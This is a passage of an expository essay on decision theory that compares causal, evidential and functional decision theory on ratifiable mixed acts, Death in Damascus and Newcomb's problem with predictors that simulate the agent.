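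Once the acts tie, Joyce permits either of them and any mixture. The agent may regret whatever he does, but Joyce doesn't think this is a fault when he would have regretted every alternative too. Tossing an uncorrelated coin is now ratifiable, because it leaves his credence at one half, so shooting, refraining and tossing are all worth 0 on the supposition that he tosses.

Plommer tentatively accepts this account of the agent's final credences but objects to Joyce's later statement of the view, on which every mixed act is permissible. If a predictor foresees the results of randomising, a mixed act is worth far less than the pure acts to someone who is sure he will choose it. In the case of the neighbour's envelope, the toss was worth 5 × (1 − c), where c is the man's credence that he will toss. A man who is evenly torn between the cities and sure that he won't open the envelope values the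 toss at 5, the same as each city, so Joyce's permission is correct for him. He loses that permission as he becomes more confident that he will open it, because the toss is then worth less to him.

The same is true of the pure acts. If Paul feels his hand moving towards the button, his credence that he will press it rises, and refraining looks better. According to Plommer, Paul can complete either act only if his credences stay level until he has irrevocably acted, which is hard to believe, or if he goes through with a decision he has come to regard as worse than the alternative.

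### Why some mixture is usually ratifiable

Plommer reports that Arntzenius and Wallace both proved that a ratifiable mixture always exists if the predictor foresees only the weights. The reasoning is easiest to follow for two cities. Let w be the weight the man puts on Aleppo, and let g(w) be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that choice. On the supposition that he has chosen w, Aleppo is better than Damascus by

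10 × (1 − g(w)) − 10 × g(w) = 10 − 20 × g(w)

If w is 0, Death is almost certainly in Damascus and the difference is close to 10. If w is 1, the difference is close to −10. If g changes continuously, the difference must be zero at some weight in between. At that weight the two cities are equally good, and any mixture of them is as good as either, because the result is independent of the prediction. The mixture with that weight is therefore ratifiable.

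When there are more than two acts, the proof can use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem by matching each mixture with every mixture that would be best supposing the agent has chosen the first. Under suitable continuity conditions, the theorem guarantees that at least one mixture is among its own matches and is therefore ratifiable.

The continuity condition is easy to meet if the predictor learns about the weights from trials. Suppose Death spins a copy of the man's spinner once and goes wherever it points. Then g(w) = w, and the fair spinner is ratifiable. If he spins three times and follows the majority,

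g(w) = w³ + 3w²(1 − w)

which is steeper but still equals one half when w does.

The case is different if Death knows the exact weights and goes to the likelier city, because g then jumps from 0 to 1 at w = 0.5. Whether anything is ratifiable depends on what he does about a fair coin. If he always goes to Aleppo, a man who has chosen the coin values it at 5 and Damascus at 10, and nothing is ratifiable. In a game, Death would be indifferent at this point, so he could respond with any odds, and an equilibrium includes the odds that keep the man indifferent too. A predictor who follows a fixed rule might not use those odds. Plommer's version of the game show for a host who foresees only weights does specify the odds needed. If the contestant's weight on box A is exactly 11/20, the host puts the money there with probability 9/20.

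### A penalty that removes every ratifiable act

Oesterheld and Conitzer use a discontinuity to answer a buyer who follows Harper's rule when facing their seller. If the buyer has a coin the seller can't predict, and there is no penalty for tossing it, his only ratifiable option is to buy each box with probability one half, and he makes money. If the seller leaves both boxes empty when she predicts a toss, that option is no longer ratifiable. The table again uses a seller who is right 75% of the time, with her mistakes spread evenly. Each row corresponds to a different supposition about what the buyer has chosen.

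| He has chosen | U(red) | U(blue) | U(nothing) | U(toss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Toss | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

No act is ratifiable, because none has the highest value in its own row. Mixing the acts with different weights doesn't help. If he supposes he has chosen any mixture with some chance of buying a box, then both boxes are probably empty and walking away is better.

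The fixed-point argument fails because the penalty does not shrink as the mixture approaches a pure act. A buyer who takes the red box with probability 0.999 faces the same penalty as one who tosses a fair coin. But if he takes it with probability 1, the blue box is probably full.

A seller who could judge the buyer only from trial runs would impose a more gradual penalty. Suppose she runs his device twice. If the results differ, she leaves both boxes empty, and if they match, she fills the boxes as usual. When he buys each box with probability x and nothing with probability n, each box is full with probability n² + x². Buying a box is worth exactly 0 when x is about 0.24 and n about 0.53, and that mixture is ratifiable. But it earns him nothing on average, the same as not buying. An evidential reasoner who could choose the weights would buy each box about 10% of the time and gain about 19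 cents on average, because purchases that rare usually don't show up in two trials.

A follower of Harper's rule could insist that an agent should be able to hide even the fact that he is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well declare all problems like Newcomb's impossible or irrelevant. Hiding the randomisation would be especially hard for a buyer who consistently follows the rule, since a seller who knows this can work out when he will randomise.

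### Schwarz's four cases

In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz separates Death's ability to foresee the merchant's coin toss from his ability to foresee what breaks the tie when the merchant can't decide. Death may be just as good at the second as at the first. The fee is d, and the scores are averages over many merchants.

| Death can foresee | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − d |
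| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The follower of CDT gets his scores by staying undecided between the cities. The top two rows show an advantage for CDT only if EDT's followers can't choose to act on a whim. The third row is the one that matters for Ahmed's objection.

Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision there. In Skyrms's model, indecision is worth the average value of the acts, which is 5. But if Death can foresee the tie-break, an undecided man should expect to die, so his indecision is worth about 0. This applies Plommer's point about averages to a state of mind. Indecision is then unstable, because both cities and the merchant's coin look better than remaining undecided. A firm decision for one city is also unstable, because the other would look better, and so is a decision to buy the coin, because either city is worth the full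 5 without the fee.

One response would be to condemn every option, which Schwarz finds odd. Another is to accept, with Harper, that the theory yields no recommendation. Schwarz also mentions adding a rule for choosing among the unstable states, and suggests comparing how good each looks to someone in it. A decision to go to either city is worth about 0 to a man who has made it, and indecision is no better. A decision to buy the coin is worth 5 − d to a man who has made it, so buying the coin is best under this rule.

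For a definite choice A, this comparison uses U_A(A), which equals V(A). When no option is ratifiable, a follower of CDT who adopted the suggestion would therefore rank his choices as EDT does. He would buy the merchant's coin, and he would walk away from the seller who penalises randomising, because the figures on the diagonal of her table are −0.50, −0.50, 0 and −0.50. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where that act is ratifiable. The drawback is that evidential value would decide his choice in the cases where critics of CDT had wanted it to.

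The combined rule can still go badly wrong when the only ratifiable act is a poor one. Harper discusses an example by Skyrms in which an agent chooses one of three shells, and a very good predictor has already placed money according to her prediction. If she predicted shell 1, she put 10 cents under it and nothing under the others. If she predicted shell 2, she put $10 under it and $100 under shell 3. If she predicted shell 3, she put $20 under it and $200 under shell 2. Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure act, but another shell has a higher U unless the agent is more than 99.86% confident that she predicted shell 1.

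Harper's solution is to let the agent randomise. If the agent takes shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and the predictor has predicted one of them with the same probabilities but independently of the agent's randomising device, each of the two shells has an expected value of about $73.33. The mixture is ratifiable and has the same expected value, so Harper's rule no longer leads the agent to choose shell 1.

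But suppose she foresees the device's result, and the agent can choose only the device or one of the three shells. Choosing the device now pays $10 two times in three and $20 otherwise, an average of $13.33. Given that he has chosen it, shells 2 and 3 are still worth $73.33 each, so the choice is not ratifiable. Harper's rule then requires him to take shell 1 for 10 cents, although he could be almost certain of $20 by choosing shell 3. He would regret shell 3, because shell 2 would have paid $200, but that seems a weak reason to settle for 10 cents.

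## Predictors that simulate the agent

Like most of the stories so far, the shell game assumes a predictor who is nearly always right, without explaining how. Neal thinks that her method can change what a participant should do. A predictor who sorts people by education, birthplace and similar facts could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, and he argues that the rational choice against her is to take both boxes. But he doubts that she could reach, say, 99.99% accuracy this way. A person's decision can depend on details of his brain that nobody else shares, so statistics about other people won't reveal it. To be that accurate, she would have to scan his brain and, before he starts deliberating, finish a computer simulation of his deliberation, the room he will sit in and any coin he will toss there.

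Neal also assumes functionalism, roughly the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on its material. An accurate simulation of the participant would then be conscious and have the same thoughts as the real one, so neither could tell from his thoughts which of the two he was. The simulated participant chooses first, and the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty according to his choice. The real participant chooses afterwards. A man facing the boxes must therefore allow that his choice may cause the prediction. Aaronson suggested this in 2005, and Neal works out its consequences in detail.

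### A single simulation

The table shows what the real participant receives, depending on who the man is and what his counterpart does.

| | Man is real, simulation took one box | Man is real, simulation took both | Man is the simulation, real participant takes one box | Man is the simulation, real participant takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
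| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If the man is real, taking one box loses $1,000 whatever the simulation did. If he is the simulation, it gains the real participant $1,000,000 whatever the real participant does later. The man gives each possibility a probability of one half, so

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = 1/2 × (−1,000) + 1/2 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

and CDT recommends taking one box. EDT does too. If R is the predictor's accuracy, V is higher for one box by 999,000 × R. This is about twice the causal difference when R is close to 1, because V also takes into account that his counterpart will probably make the same choice.

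The calculation assumes that a simulated man would want the real participant to have the money. If he cared only about himself, his choice as a simulation would make no difference to him, since the simulation ends soon afterwards either way. He should then choose as if he were real, and CDT would recommend both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who can never rule out being the real participant. Neal sets aside the possibility that there is no real participant and no money, though he admits it would be a major worry in practice. It favours neither choice, because neither would then matter.

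People who reject functionalism can resist the argument. They may deny that a computer could simulate a person's thoughts in enough detail, or hold that the simulation would have no experiences. On the second view, a man who knows that he has experiences also knows that he is the real participant, and Neal thinks that he should take both boxes. But doubts about functionalism are not enough to change CDT's advice. If s is the man's credence that he is the simulation, taking one box is better whenever

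1,000,000 × s > 1,000 × (1 − s)

which is true if s is above about 0.1%. A man who gives functionalism only one chance in a hundred, and thinks he would be equally likely to be either person if it were true, has a credence of 0.5% and should still take one box.

Neal concludes that the appeal of one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor does not support EDT, because CDT agrees with it there. The same reasoning does much less for CDT in Damascus. Suppose Death simulates the man once and writes down the city that the simulation chooses. If the simulation buys the merchant's coin, Death can't foresee how the real coin will land, so he picks a city at random. The fee is 0.1, and the man thinks his counterpart is equally likely to go to either city. If the man is real, each city is worth 5 and the coin 4.9. If he is the simulation, he determines what Death writes, but the real man is still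 equally likely to be in either place, so everything he can do is worth 5. Therefore

U(Aleppo) = U(Damascus) = 5

U(coin) = 1/2 × 4.9 + 1/2 × 5 = 4.95

Buying the coin is now worse than not buying it by only half the fee, because a simulated purchase costs the real man nothing. But no belief about his counterpart would make buying it the best choice. A follower of CDT who takes one box because he may be a simulation will therefore still refuse the coin.

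### Randomising against three simulations

A predictor who can't simulate someone perfectly might run several simulations, with some randomness in each to represent what she doesn't know, and follow the majority. Neal works out what happens with three runs if the participant takes one box with probability p and each run draws its own random numbers. At least two runs take one box with probability

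p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The policy of choosing with these weights is therefore worth

1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

which is highest when p is about 0.99983. This means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times, and it is worth about eight cents more than always taking one.

The eight cents come from the majority vote, because a single run that takes both boxes doesn't empty the opaque box. The box is empty only if at least two of the three runs take both boxes, which happens about once in 12 million times and costs 8.3 cents on average. The real participant collects an extra $1,000 once in 6,000 times, which is worth 16.7 cents on average.

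Neal also derives the weights from the participant's own point of view. He has one chance in four of being real and three in four of being a run. As a run, he affects the prediction only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Hence

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = 1/4 × (−1,000) + 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

This is zero at the same value of p, so a participant who has settled on that mixture does not regret the act it selects. Two boxes would look better to him at a slightly higher p, and one box would at a slightly lower one. V gives the same difference, because his beliefs about the others depend on his weights and not on the result of his device. Neal takes the example to refute the idea that a person and his simulations necessarily make the same choice.

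Taking both boxes for certain (p = 0) is also a stable policy. The difference is then −250. Someone who is sure that the others will all take both boxes has no causal reason to take one, since a single run can't change the majority. If everyone reasons this way, the real participant gets $1,000. For a similar problem, Neal thinks it reasonable to choose the stable policy with the higher expected utility, which here is the mixture. Without such a rule, a follower of CDT who starts out nearly certain of taking both boxes will still take both.

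### When the runs copy the seed

The gain depends on the runs drawing separate random numbers. Suppose instead that the man chooses with an ordinary number generator and the predictor copies its seed into all three runs. Every run then gets the result that the real generator will give. Neal does not work out this case, but the arithmetic is short. With probability p, everyone takes one box and the real participant gets $1,000,000. Otherwise everyone takes both and he gets $1,000. The policy is worth

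1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p)

and is best when p = 1.

| Probability of taking one box | Each run draws its own numbers | Every run copies the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000.00 | $1,000,000.00 |
| 5,999/6,000 | $1,000,000.08 | $999,833.50 |
| 0.99 | $999,712 | $990,010 |
| 0.9 | $972,100 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

The mixture that gained eight cents on average now loses $166.50. The man and all three runs get the same output from the generator, so whenever he takes both boxes, the runs do too and the opaque box is empty. The box is therefore empty once in 6,000 times instead of once in 12 million, and he never collects $1,001,000. The formula is the same as for Aaronson's rule, but under that rule the box's contents could fail to match his choice.

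Copying the seed also causes trouble for CDT. While the man deliberates, he doesn't know whether he is the real participant or one of the three runs, and he holds the other choices fixed. If he is a run, the other two are certain to agree with each other, so the predictor will follow them whatever he does. If he is real, taking both boxes gains $1,000. So

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = 1/4 × (−1,000) + 3/4 × 0 = −250

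for every value of p. CDT recommends both boxes, the runs all take them, and the real participant leaves with $1,000. EDT recommends taking one box, because if the man does so the others do too. Possibly being a simulation was enough to make a follower of CDT take one box when there was one simulation, but it isn't enough when there are three identical ones.

A defender of CDT might answer that three identical runs are one person, whose choice settles all three. CDT would then again recommend taking one box. Neal asks a related question about computer programs: whether two identical runs of a conscious program would produce two conscious beings or only one, and whether the answer matters. It makes a difference of $999,000 to a follower of CDT who faces this predictor.

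### Choosing the output of a decision procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends one box in this case without needing to count minds. It tells an agent to treat his choice as the output of a decision procedure that other people or machines may also be running, and to ask which output would lead to the best outcome. *Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but both displays depend on the answer to the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence and contrast it with mere correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in place of the first would not have changed the colour of the second.

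A predictor who has an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. CDT holds her forecast fixed, while FDT lets it vary with the output of the procedure. Write F(A) for the expected utility of A under FDT:

F(A) = Σ P(s if the procedure output A) × u(A,s)

where s ranges over the relevant states, such as a full or empty box. In Newcomb's problem F has the same values as V, so FDT recommends one box. The same method applies to weights. If all three simulations run the man's procedure, a change in the weights it selects would change them in every run. FDT therefore recommends 0.99983 when the runs draw their own numbers and 1 when they copy his seed. This advice would be the same if the simulations had no experiences and the man knew that he was real.

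F and V can differ, as in the case of the letter about termites. Soares and Levinstein argue that an agent's procedure affects whether she receives the letter, because the predictor has modelled her response, but not whether she has termites. FDT therefore recommends against paying, while EDT recommends paying. This argument is their answer to the question, left open in the case of the merchant's coin, of which correlations between an act and a good outcome give the agent a reason to act.

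### Death, with and without a coin

In Soares and Levinstein's version of Death in Damascus, life is worth $1,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. They suppose that a follower of CDT ends her deliberation by tossing a mental coin weighted to match her final credences, 0.5005 for staying and 0.4995 for fleeing. The coin seems random to her, but Death knows how it will land. She always dies, and almost half the time she has also spent a dollar on fleeing. A follower of FDT reasons that Death will be wherever her decision procedure sends her, so staying is worth $0 and fleeing −$1, and she stays.

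The assumption about the mental coin is theirs. Joyce would allow the agent to choose either city outright, but Death can foresee that choice too, so she would still die, and she would also lose the dollar if she fled.

When the merchant offers a truly random coin for $1 and travel is free, FDT recommends buying it:

F(Aleppo) = F(Damascus) = 0

F(coin) = 1/2 × 1,000 − 1 = 499

CDT also values the coin at 499, but still ranks it below the better city. The theories disagree about whether Death's entry would have been the same if the agent had gone straight to the other city. If the coin is a random number generator and Death has its seed, Death would foresee both the toss and its result from the agent's procedure. F(coin) is then −1, and FDT recommends keeping the dollar.

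Soares and Levinstein add a case meant to count against every standard version of CDT, in which the agent can also climb Mount Olympus. Each city is worth 1,000 if Death is elsewhere and 0 if he is there. Olympus is worth 500 if Death is there, because she gets to speak with the gods after she dies, and −1 if he isn't. Both cities are better than Olympus wherever Death has gone, so CDT rules out the climb. FDT recommends it, because it values each city at 0 and Olympus at 500. The agent would do equally well to choose between the cities with a free coin toss that Death can't foresee, which is also worth 500. A follower of CDT will reply that, with Death's location held fixed, anyone who climbs could have had at least 500 more by going to one of the cities.

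The advice also depends on how Death decides whom to warn, which the original story doesn't specify. Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, an online entry on the problem, considers two possible rules using a closely related approach called logical decision theory. Under the first, Death warns people only when the warning will lead to their deaths the next day, and collects everyone else without one. A man who always fled to Aleppo when warned would then die of any fatal accident awaiting him there, and would also die, unwarned, of any awaiting him in Damascus, so he does better to stay. Under the second, Death spares the people he can't consistently warn. A man should then respond to a warning by going somewhere as safe as possible, such as near a good hospital, because Death will have fewer occasions to warn him. Neither rule settles what Death does about a man who would respond by tossing a coin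 whose result Death can't foresee, since Death can't tell whether the warning would kill him.

### What counts as the same procedure

Neal doubts that FDT adds much to CDT. If a predictor goes only by categories such as education and birthplace, she is not running the participant's procedure, even approximately. If FDT then recommends two boxes, its followers leave with $1,000 like other two-boxers and can no longer claim to do better than CDT. If it recommends one box because the predictor learned from earlier participants who also had decision procedures, the participant has to imagine that a different output from his own procedure would have changed what those people did, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical". If the predictor does simulate the participant accurately, Neal thinks FDT is superfluous, because CDT already recommends one box. He allows that a simulation might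 be accurate enough to share the participant's procedure but not to be conscious, and that FDT might have an advantage in that case.

The charge that FDT is superfluous holds for Newcomb's problem with one conscious simulation. It fails for three identical runs if each is a separate person, since CDT then recommends taking both boxes. It also fails in Damascus, where CDT still recommends that a man who may be a simulation refuse the merchant's coin, while FDT recommends that he buy it. Neal's point about categories is harder to answer. If Death predicts people from statistical records, as Lu's Regression Hypothesis supposes, a defender of FDT must say whether the records share enough with the man's procedure for Death's entry to depend on it. If the entry doesn't depend on his procedure, F and U agree and FDT also recommends refusing the coin.

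No accepted definition settles such questions. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that there is not yet a full theory of when two procedures are similar enough, or of what would be true if a procedure had a different output. The second gap is especially awkward because a procedure that outputs "buy the coin" when given certain information does so as a matter of logic. Supposing that it outputs "go to Aleppo" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this difficulty technical rather than philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But these mathematicians usually don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent who has worked out what his procedure will do has to reason about an output he knows is impossible.

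For now, the person applying FDT has to supply the dependencies. They seem clear in Newcomb's problem and Damascus, because each story includes someone who models the agent. In Egan's case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and Soares and Levinstein say there are several ways to model this. They prefer to treat being a psychopath as a matter of what one's decision procedure would do in various circumstances. If Paul's procedure output "press", he would be a psychopath, so he should not press. But they also mention a model in which his psychopathy partly controls his actions and does not depend on his procedure. On that model, his procedure's output would not affect whether he is a psychopath, so he would lose that reason not to press.
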